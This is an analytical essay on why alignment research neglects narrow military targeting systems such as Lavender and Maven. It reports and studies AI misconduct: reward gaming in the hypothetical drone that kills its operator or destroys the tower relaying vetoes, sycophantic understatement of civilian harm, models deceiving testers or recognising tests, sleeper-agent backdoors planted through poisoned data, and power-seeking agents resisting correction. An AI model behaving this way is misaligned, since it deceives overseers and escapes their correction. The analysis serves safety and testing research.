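In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new conditions, where the system competently pursues the wrong aim. That competence distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary failure under distribution shift. The Air Force program that was right only about a quarter of the time from a new camera angle may be a case of ordinary failure.

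A classifier can show a simpler version of the problem, which engineers call shortcut learning, even though it doesn't pursue goals. Suppose nearly all the army trucks in its training images had canvas covers and few civilian vehicles did. The classifier may have learned to detect canvas instead of army trucks. If the army then uses it in a district where farmers cover their trucks with canvas, it may still detect canvas accurately but misidentify the farmers' trucks as military.

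An accuracy test in the original district could easily miss this, because canvas covers and army trucks appear together there. Engineers would have to edit the images, adding a canvas cover to a farm lorry and removing one from an army truck. If the score rose for the lorry and fell for the truck, they would know the model had learned to detect canvas.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that earns rewards for advice consistent with existing doctrine and then performs badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. They classify this as goal misgeneralisation. It could just as well be specification gaming, since commanders presumably wanted to win and rewarded consistency with doctrine as a substitute. Better training data could help if the rewarded goal was right, but a wrong goal has to be changed.

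A narrow system can also learn to pursue the wrong outcome. Wood and colleagues describe Centaur, software from the German company Helsing that flew a fighter jet in air-combat tests while a person on board supervised. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Centaur does one job, but it could develop this problem because it chooses a series of actions to reach an outcome. For this risk, whether a model chooses actions in this way matters more than how many tasks it can do.

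### Sycophancy and deception

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A classifier can't do this because it receives only an image, and it returns the same score whether or not the officer hopes to see a truck. A commander can get more of the wanted answers by lowering the threshold, but that results from the commander's choice rather than from sycophancy in the classifier.

A ranking system could develop something similar if engineers repeatedly retrained it on officers' approvals. Officers who favoured one kind of target would see more of those targets, approve more, and so add more to the next round of training data.

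A language model can be sycophantic within a single conversation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model might understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. A tester could check for this by giving the model the same reports twice, once with a note that the commander favours the strike, and comparing the estimates.

Deception is causing someone to believe something false because the false belief serves the deceiver's aims. It requires a representation of what the other person believes. The form that worries testers most also requires the system to recognise a test, so that it can behave well until the test is over. A classifier can mislead an officer by giving a wrong answer a high score, as the Air Force program could have done, but it has no representation of the officer.

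Language models have tried to deceive researchers in company tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did. There is no public evidence that one has deceived officers using a targeting platform. A model that translates single messages would have less opportunity to deceive than an agent working on a long task.

A classifier can pass its tests and still fail in use if an enemy has tampered with its training data. Suppose someone adds images of army trucks with a small yellow sticker and labels them civilian. The model might do well on ordinary test images but classify any army truck with the sticker as civilian. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call models with hidden behaviour of this kind "sleeper agents" and say the behaviour can survive standard safety measures. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned examples compromised a language model. In the truck example, the deceiver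 would be whoever planted the images rather than the model, but testers would still have to search for the trigger.

### Checking and correcting

Scalable oversight is alignment researchers' term for supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. The difficulty depends on the task, so even a simple model's output can be very hard to check. An officer can send a drone back to confirm that a model has correctly identified a truck, but a drone can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. According to +972 Magazine, a book by an Israeli intelligence commander recommends rating people on hundreds or thousands of features. Humans choose the features at first, and the machine later finds its own. An officer would struggle to check a rating based on so many features.

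Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to invest in scalable oversight, including automated ways to detect faults. For a scoring system, a thorough audit of a random sample would be a start. Investigating 400 of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list for five hours each would take 2,000 hours, compared with 185,000 hours for the whole list. The sample would be enough to estimate the list's precision, but it wouldn't identify the wrong names among the other 36,600. One of +972's sources said the policy was that even if you didn't know the machine was right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine." A 90% success rate is some evidence about each person on the list, but it doesn't remove the duty to verify each target.

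The last concept is acceptance of correction, or corrigibility, which means that a system lets people change it, overrule it or switch it off. To resist correction, a system would need a way to prevent it and an aim that it would frustrate. A classifier has neither, so engineers can retrain or delete it whenever they like.

An army may fail to correct a model that would accept any correction, as Sylvia suggests Israel's army did. Testing the model for corrigibility wouldn't reveal the army's failure. A language-model agent with control over parts of a platform might be able to resist correction, but no case of this in a targeting system is publicly known.

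### Labels that count civil defence workers as militants

If Lavender's training data included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, as one of +972's sources said, the fault lay in the specification, not the model.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model with those labels produces a list of 11,800 people: 9,000 fighters, 1,600 civil defence workers, and 1,200 other civilians whose phone records resemble those of civil defence workers. An evaluator who uses the training definition will count the first two groups as correct and report 1,200 errors and a precision of 90%. An officer who wants only fighters will count 2,800 errors, which makes the precision 76%.

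The 1,200 other civilians are errors by either definition. The source argued to +972 that even someone who thought civil defence workers deserved to be killed should object to training on their communications, because that training made the system more likely to select other civilians by mistake.

Accounts differ on how people's definition of a militant got into Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, uses positive unlabeled learning. In this method, engineers label some known members of a group, and the model searches the unlabeled rest of the population for people who resemble them. Elliott instead reads the published descriptions as meaning that people told the machine which attributes a Hamas member has. In both accounts people supplied the definition, through labels in the first and a set of rules in the second.

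Positive unlabeled learning has a further weakness, because an unlabeled person may be a civilian or an undiscovered member. One common version estimates the probability that someone is on the list of known members, then divides it by the share of all members who are on that list. Suppose an army knows of 1,000 members and believes there are 4,000 in all, so it divides by a quarter. A man with a 20% chance of being on the list would get a score of 80%. If there were really only 2,000 members, the correct score would be 40%. The army's overestimate would have doubled his score, and the army couldn't detect the error from the training data.

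The method also assumes that the known members are typical. B., the senior officer, told +972 that the army hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. So the known members were probably more senior than most of the people Lavender was meant to find. It isn't publicly known which version of the method Lavender's developers used, if they used it at all, or whether they adjusted for this.

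Whether the labels were a mistake depends on whose intention counts. B. didn't want police and civil defence workers on the list, but his commanders may have. Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and warns that similarly broad definitions in training data would carry over into a model's output. If commanders deliberately chose such a definition, the model would be aligned with them, and any objection to it would be legal and moral.

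The definition can also change after training. Emelie Andersin's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, criticises the army for reportedly using a fluid definition of "Hamas operative" that it could widen. Another of +972's sources asked whether the term covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong to it. Engineers can't label those people correctly until the army decides, and if it changes its decision during a war, the old labels no longer match what it wants.

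### The model, the threshold, the officer and the quota

Each part of a targeting operation can do its job while the operation as a whole produces results that nobody would defend. Suppose the army tells a unit to find 60 army trucks a day to target in the district with 1,000 vehicles. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags only 35 vehicles, so the unit lowers the threshold to 0.7 and gets 135, of which 40 are army trucks. Even an officer who recognised every army truck would have to approve 20 civilian vehicles to reach 60. A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the district has only 50 army trucks.

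Someone would have to examine the model, the threshold, the officer and the quota together to discover why the unit was attacking farmers. An engineer who tested only the classifier would find unchanged error rates, and a psychologist who studied only the officer might find no automation bias.

Probasco and colleagues recommend part of this when they ask commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of the human-machine team as a single system. Sylvia (2025) writes in the yearbook of IEMed, a Mediterranean studies institute, that an army's operating procedures ultimately determine what effect its AI has. An analyst who spoke to The National (2024) went further, saying that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had the wrong rules and not because the machines were malfunctioning. That is too strong, since Lavender could have had both bad rules and bad labels. But Israeli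 officers described pressure for more targets and a threshold that fell when targets ran short, the same conditions that led the unit in the example to attack civilians.

Looking at the whole arrangement makes it easier to see who can fix each problem. Engineers control the labels, but only the commander who set the quota can remove it. Testing the whole arrangement is harder, though, because it takes officers, realistic files and time, whereas an army can run a classifier on a million stored images overnight.

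One objection to defining a misaligned system as any system that doesn't do what people want is that the definition is too broad. It would make a cracked camera lens an alignment failure, and "misalignment" would mean no more than "fault".

One way to separate alignment problems from ordinary engineering faults is to ask whether the problem would remain if every part worked as specified. Problems caused by bad labels or an impossible quota would remain because the specification itself is wrong, whereas a cracked lens is an engineering fault. By this test, the outdated record in Minab was mostly an engineering fault.

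Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the need. For a classifier, alignment scrutiny is largely a kind of validation. The main difference from conventional validation is that much of what a classifier is supposed to do exists only in thousands of labelled examples, rather than in written requirements that people can read and argue over, as they can for a bridge. Even the developers may not know what the classifier has learned from those examples.

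### Alignment testing or safety engineering

Rosen and Anderson-Samways think military testing should include alignment failures. Language models are now part of targeting platforms, and in experiments such models have met their goals in unintended ways and flattered their users. A test of average accuracy might miss this behaviour, and so might an officer under time pressure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want to stress-test decision support on simulated "military ranges" to find out how misaligned behaviour might arise. They say only that these failures could plausibly affect military operations, which is fair given how little information is public.

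Khlaaf would start from the harm a system could do. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, she and West trace modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can test a design against that kind of limit. Khlaaf and West argue that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that AI companies have taken over that decision. Measuring how rarely a model deceives its testers doesn't set a limit on how many families may be misidentified.

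They also reject average human performance as the standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. On this view, it wouldn't be enough for Maven to match the analysts' 84%.

Khlaaf also objects that talk of a machine's intentions shifts blame. In her interview about the Airwars project, she said accountability should always rest with the system's designers and the people who deploy it.

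For a system like Lavender, Khlaaf's approach would probably find more problems than a search for deception or sycophancy. Someone who demanded its false-positive rate at every threshold, and a maximum allowed rate, would have learned a lot. Israeli staff did check Lavender's accuracy and got 90%, but that figure depended on how the check defined a militant. A safety engineer would also have needed to question the labels, as an alignment researcher would.

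Reliability figures can also hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose a language model estimates civilian deaths for 100 proposed strikes, half of which the commander favours. It understates deaths by five in each favoured strike and overstates them by five in each of the others. The average error is zero and the typical error is five, but neither figure shows that the errors make the commander's preferred strikes look less deadly than they are and the others more deadly. A tester can find the pattern by comparing the two groups, without claiming that the model intends anything. The designers would still be responsible for the pattern.

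Wood and colleagues would say that the argument is too general. They compare a facial recognition system that might match the wrong person with an audio tool that might misunderstand a harmless local expression. A system that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may have learned too little about the worst failures, because the data is often lost when an aircraft crashes. Asking whether "military AI" is aligned makes little sense when the faults have so little in common. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, agrees and says that nobody can evaluate these systems effectively in the abstract.

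This is the most useful of the three positions for deciding what to test, but it should be extended to judge each system in a particular use. Wood and colleagues deliberately set aside how armies use each system, though they acknowledge that the context usually matters more than the system itself. The same classifier would be acceptable for choosing which trucks to photograph but indefensible for the unit with the quota of 60. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' tests then make most sense for the language models in a platform, and Khlaaf's limits for every part of it.

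### In the Moment

The Pentagon has paid for alignment research on decision aids, though not on aids for choosing targets. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in situations with no agreed right answer. An ordinary accuracy test is impossible in such situations because experts would disagree about the labels. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

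*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an early study for the programme, tested small language models on 62 triage scenarios. Each scenario offered choices that reflected a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or "moral desert" (favouring patients who have behaved well). The researchers first gave the models no guidance, then an instruction describing the level they wanted. In a third version, they sampled five answers under the instruction for a high level and five under the instruction for a low one. They counted each answer under the wanted instruction as a vote for the choice it selected, and each answer under the opposite instruction as a vote against it.

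| Model and method | Matched a high target | Matched a low target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no guidance | 49% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction and voting | 83% | 86% |
| Falcon 7B, no guidance | 61% | 39% |
| Falcon 7B, instruction | 58% | 39% |
| Falcon 7B, instruction and voting | 47% | 49% |

The method worked well on one model and hardly at all on the other. The scenarios were also fairly easy, since cognitive scientists had written them to make it obvious to people which choice went with which attribute. Only three of the 62 scenarios tested whether a model would stick to a protocol.

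A decision can match a target attribute and still be bad. *ALIGN* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of triage, describes a model deciding whether to first treat an injured thief or a person who tried to stop him. With no special guidance, the model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When the researchers set it to value moral desert highly, it treated the other person first, citing greater "moral merit". *ALIGN* presents this as successful alignment, but many doctors would call that choice a serious breach of medical ethics.

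The programme's evaluators then asked whether people prefer an AI that shares their priorities. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The participants made triage decisions, which the researchers used to build a profile of each person. The participants then saw decisions by different AI systems and rated their trust in each system. When choosing between an AI matched to their own profile and an unmatched baseline, they picked the matched one 85% of the time.

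The link with trust was much weaker. The correlation between how closely an AI matched a participant and how much the participant trusted it was about 0.22, so the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. These results are compatible, because a forced choice can reveal even a slight preference. The participants were choosing between two AI systems, so the 85% doesn't show they would rather delegate to an AI than decide for themselves.

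The contractor Kitware blurs this distinction when it describes the programme's second phase. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the goal as raising the preference for matched systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%, which the medics' result would meet. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a far bigger change, and the medics' choices are not evidence for it.

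The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and to what Kitware calls "human-off-the-loop delegation". DARPA says it wants algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently. The research may therefore help an army remove the person whose review is supposed to make decision support safe.

Dstl, the British defence laboratory, repeated the approach with military medics in October 2025. It told participants only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they were judging was an AI, which kept attitudes to AI from affecting the answers. Its notice about the trial, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gives no results.

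Matching a language model's priorities to a person's is also less precise than setting the truck classifier's threshold, which an officer can look up. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions with their own estimates of risk across 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases. If a model sends a patient to hospital whenever it estimates at least a 10% chance of an emergency, it is treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Clinicians couldn't easily predict these priorities, which varied substantially between models and settings. Claude models told to use different priorities moved in the right direction but generally not far enough.

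Kitware and its university partners count 60 publications related to In the Moment at leading AI conferences. The program's methods could in principle apply to targeting, where officers also disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable. But an aid matched to an officer who accepts high civilian losses would recommend strikes with high civilian losses, and the officer would probably prefer it to a more cautious aid. For targeting, the army would have to match the aid to the army's rules on civilian harm instead of to the person using it, and then test whether officers still took its advice when they disagreed with it.

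## Explanations for the difference, tested against the evidence

Researchers on DARPA's In the Moment programme published openly on a military decision aid, so military involvement doesn't always rule out alignment research. There appears to be no comparable body of public work on software that proposes targets. Secrecy may keep researchers away from these systems, or official rules may not cover them. Officials may assume that a human approver is enough. There may be more funding and jobs in work on commercial models, and misbehaviour that looks intentional may attract more interest than a wrong label. Alignment researchers may also think that general systems are more dangerous.

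Each explanation implies predictions about other kinds of AI, so it can be tested by comparison. Finding the cause of the neglect would not settle whether it is justified. Researchers might neglect targeting systems only because chatbots are easier to study, and that could still be the right choice.

### Secrecy

If secrecy were the main cause, alignment researchers would pay close attention to narrow systems that aren't secret, such as self-driving cars. These cars drive on public roads, can kill people, and use image-recognition models that do much the same job as the truck classifier. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) gives self-driving cars as its example of a narrow system that is out of scope. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that agenda, so the exclusion reflects more than one team's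 view. Engineers do test self-driving cars, but they mostly call this work safety engineering.

A lot of useful research also needs no access to secret systems. Anyone with public satellite images could train a vehicle classifier and test whether it had learned to detect canvas covers instead of army trucks. Chatbot researchers rarely see how people use the models either, since fewer than 1% of the safety papers in Silva's count used evidence from deployed systems, but they can experiment on the models themselves.

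Secrecy is a much better explanation for the lack of outside tests of Lavender or Maven in particular. Researchers couldn't check Lavender's labels without the Israeli army's permission, however interested they were. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that classified funding can restrict what a university laboratory publishes and whom it works with, which gives researchers who need publications a reason to avoid it. They describe this as a risk and don't count how many researchers it has put off. They also say AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat, which would keep them from examining that use.

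### Rules and the human approver

Companies began testing chatbots for misbehaviour largely without a legal duty to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, and that most such efforts are still voluntary. A lack of rules therefore can't be the whole reason targeting software gets so little alignment scrutiny.

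Rules can still prompt research. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires assessment of several risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer an AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for this risk in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, partly because nobody had done so systematically despite the requirement. A similar code for targeting software might have prompted a similar review.

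Official mandates can also leave a subject uncovered. Targeting classifiers, for example, are outside the scope of both the international safety report and the United Nations panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report further, to risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, partly to complement the panel's work.

If Rosen and Anderson-Samways are right that decision support gets little attention because it seems to preserve human judgment, officials should worry more about a model in an autonomous weapon than about the same model in a command post. The Pentagon's directive and the United Nations talks show that officials do. But a person also reads most chatbot answers before acting on them, and researchers still study chatbots intensively. The presumption that humans remain in control explains why decision support gets less attention from policymakers than autonomous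 weapons do, but not why it gets less alignment research than chatbots.

### Commercial models and beliefs about danger

Language models became easy to study as they became a large business. Anyone can question a chatbot, and researchers can download capable models and run thousands of tests on them. The companies that sell the models also employ people to test them. If researchers follow the commercial market, safety papers should have multiplied as language models spread, and in Silva's count they did. Before that growth, much of the safety research was about classifiers, which suggests that researchers tend to study whatever technology is prominent at the time.

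Alignment researchers give a different reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) focuses on general-purpose AI because progress there has been fastest and people understand the risks less well, though it acknowledges that narrow AI can also matter for safety. If this explanation is right, researchers will leave out narrow systems even when they are civilian, public and profitable. The Singapore agenda leaves out self-driving cars, an omission that money alone can't easily explain.

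Beliefs about danger do not easily explain the timing, however. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites a 2012 paper for the argument that AI systems are likely to seek power and preserve themselves whatever their goal. Eight years after that paper, Silva found only 34 safety papers at ten leading conferences. Silva's modern definition of safety may miss some early work, but the big increase came only when capable models were available to test and companies were willing to pay for the testing.

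The two causes probably reinforce each other. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes work on power-seeking AI as neglected and tractable. A student who takes a job at an AI company on this advice is acting on a belief about danger, but the company's commercial success created the job. Casper and colleagues similarly hope that their agenda will inform research funding. If funders adopt its scope, a belief about which systems matter most will shape how they spend their money. There appear to be no public data on how alignment funding is split between narrow and general systems, so it's impossible to say how far this has happened.

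### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. The society's summary of the talk, which Willison (2023) quoted on 1 June, described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. According to PolitiFact's account of the rest of the story, after the drone was further trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

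People shared the story widely online, but no such test had taken place. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment.

The scenario is a clear example of specification gaming. Suppose the drone earns ten points for each site it destroys and may attack unless its operator sends a veto. If the operator vetoes four of ten attacks, obeying earns 60 points, while killing the operator earns 100. If the designers subtract 200 points for killing the operator, doing so earns −100, but destroying the tower that relays the vetoes still earns 100. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalise every way of avoiding a veto or reward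 obedience directly.

A classifier could not behave like the drone, because it doesn't choose actions. The closest fault in a decision-support system would be a ranking model that puts easily confirmed targets first. Both systems would be scoring points in a way their designers didn't want, but only the drone seems to have a motive.

Hamilton had also warned in the talk that AI is easy to trick and deceive. That is a practical problem for image recognition, but the story that spread was about a machine turning on a person. This supports the idea that people pay more attention to AI that seems to have intentions. Secrecy may also have helped the story spread, because outsiders could not check what the Air Force had tested.

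The episode is better evidence about the public than about researchers. There is a hint of the same tendency in research. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they warn that striking positive results are probably over-represented in those studies because null results attract less attention. But neither case shows that researchers would have studied targeting classifiers if rogue drones had been less interesting.

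### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic's rules for military customers permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another of its platforms and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts are undisputed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

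Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the best AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he supported partially autonomous weapons and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The department still wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

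The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude it from defence contracts. The war with Iran began a day later. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack despite the order (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). According to The Intercept's *Trump's AI-Powered World Wars*, the military could still reach Claude through Maven, where the model was one feature of Palantir's software.

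After Anthropic sued, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November.

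The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. But the courts were considering free speech, fair procedure and the defence secretary's powers, not how accurately Claude analysed intelligence, let alone how often Maven mistook farm lorries for army trucks. Maven had been using image recognition for eight years by then.

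The protests that led Google to leave Maven in 2018 concerned image recognition, so a narrow system can attract public attention if a famous company supplies it. This favours the commercial explanation over the idea that people care only about chatbots. In both disputes, people argued mainly about what a company should agree to do rather than about testing the model.

The 2026 dispute also supports the explanation about human approvers. Both sides treated weapons without human involvement as the sensitive case, and neither objected to software that helps a person plan attacks. The dispute gives less support to secrecy as an explanation. Even Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could enforce its restrictions only by contract. The public still heard about the dispute because Anthropic was willing to argue openly.

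Earlier testing may have helped Anthropic object. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that had never investigated what its vehicle classifier responds to would have less basis for telling an army where not to use it.

Khlaaf criticises the line Anthropic drew between autonomous weapons and decision support. If its models are too unreliable for the former, she argues, they are too unreliable for the latter, because automation bias weakens the human check. The strength of this argument depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If a model makes ten mistakes in 100 proposals, a reviewer who catches eight lets two through, while one who approves everything lets through all ten, the same number as with an autonomous weapon. Anthropic couldn't see which case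 was closer to how Maven was used, so it couldn't tell whether its distinction was protecting anyone.

### How the explanations rank

The table ranks the explanations by how well they account for the shortage of alignment research on narrow military systems. A ranking for the shortage of policy attention to decision support would put the assumption about human approvers near the top.

| Explanation | What it explains best | What evidence is missing |
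|---|---|---|
| 1. Money and careers follow commercial models | The rapid growth of research on language models after 2020 | Alignment funding divided between narrow and general systems |
| 2. Researchers judge general systems more dangerous | The exclusion of narrow systems that are neither secret nor military | A survey of why researchers chose their topics |
| 3. Secrecy | The lack of outside tests of systems such as Lavender | What researchers would do if they had access |
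| 4. Rules and mandates | The gaps between official reviews | What classified rules require |
| 5. Apparent intention attracts attention | The spread of the drone story | Whether it affects researchers' choices as well |
| 6. A human approver seems enough | The focus on autonomous weapons over decision support | Whether officials order less testing when a person approves |

The evidence supports the first two explanations almost equally. The timing supports the one based on commercial models, while the treatment of self-driving cars supports the one based on researchers' beliefs. A survey might not settle which matters more, because researchers who chose a topic for the salary may sincerely believe it is also the most important one.

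An army could test the third explanation by releasing an old vehicle classifier with its training images and labels. If secrecy has been the main obstacle, alignment researchers should quickly start publishing on the classifier. If hardly anyone does, the first two explanations will look stronger.

### The case for putting general systems first

The first argument is that general-purpose models can acquire skills nobody chose to give them, such as breaking into computer networks. Training the truck classifier on a million more images may make it better at recognising trucks, but it won't learn to do that. Casper and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping someone make biological weapons.

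A general system might also acquire goals that nobody chose, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says could happen through a badly specified goal or goal misgeneralisation. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, since both would help it succeed. If it became capable enough to prevent people from correcting it, the loss of control could be permanent. An army can still delete a bad classifier, although its errors may already have killed people.

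80,000 Hours adds that the time for developing safeguards may be short. A defender of current priorities could also argue that alignment researchers should work on the problem that nobody else is equipped to solve. Armies have test offices, engineers and lawyers whose job is to examine weapons, and humanitarian organisations investigate attacks, but few other professions are prepared for an AI system that deceives its testers.

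The evidence for loss-of-control risk is still limited. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

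That doesn't refute the case, because some of the missing evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly. A realistic test of whether an AI system can escape human control could let it escape. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025. It found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise a test. But Casper and colleagues cite later tests by Apollo Research in which Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo couldn't treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

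### Whether the division of labour works

The division of labour makes sense only if the people responsible for weapons can test modern AI well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification procedures were designed for conventional systems and offer little guidance on measuring AI. They also report that armed forces around the world worry about their own lack of AI expertise. The paper gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An experienced weapons tester might not think to check for this failure if the model had passed every test at home. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its independent test office.

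Critics can point to deaths that have already happened, while the worst harms from general AI are still hypothetical. This is a strong argument for testing targeting systems, but a less clear one for alignment research. Israel set by policy how many civilians it was prepared to kill in each strike, and the error in Minab began with an outdated record. Better research on what models learn might have exposed bad labels in Lavender, but it would have prevented few of the deaths caused by that policy or the outdated record. No public evidence shows how many people have died because a targeting model learned the wrong thing.

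Decision support could also be a way to lose control. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive form in which competition or trust leads people to hand important decisions to AI until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. An army that approves thousands of scores it can't check is at least partway to this loss of control, even if the model has no goals. Uuk and colleagues leave this form out of their review and concentrate on systems that seek power. The neglect of decision support therefore seems hard to defend, even for someone mainly concerned with loss of control.

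Suppose general AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. That invented figure amounts to eight million expected deaths, but the two problems should be compared by what a little more work on each would achieve. One per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count for 2025 is about 13. If 13 more papers on general systems reduced the risk by one part in 10,000, they would save 800 lives on average. If they reduced it by one part in a million, they would save eight. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Thirteen good papers on targeting classifiers might well save more than eight lives, but they might not save as many as 800.

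This uncertainty is a reason to work on both general systems and targeting systems. Alignment researchers can reasonably spend most of their effort on general systems, because the possible harm is much larger and could be permanent. But that doesn't justify doing almost no work on targeting systems, particularly when a small team could start with public images and existing methods. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to take loss of control seriously without diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence, and researchers could reasonably follow the same advice.

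Armies bear most of the responsibility, because only they can open their systems to testing. If they want alignment researchers to leave the work to military testers, they need to publish enough about their methods and error rates for outsiders to judge whether the testers are doing it.
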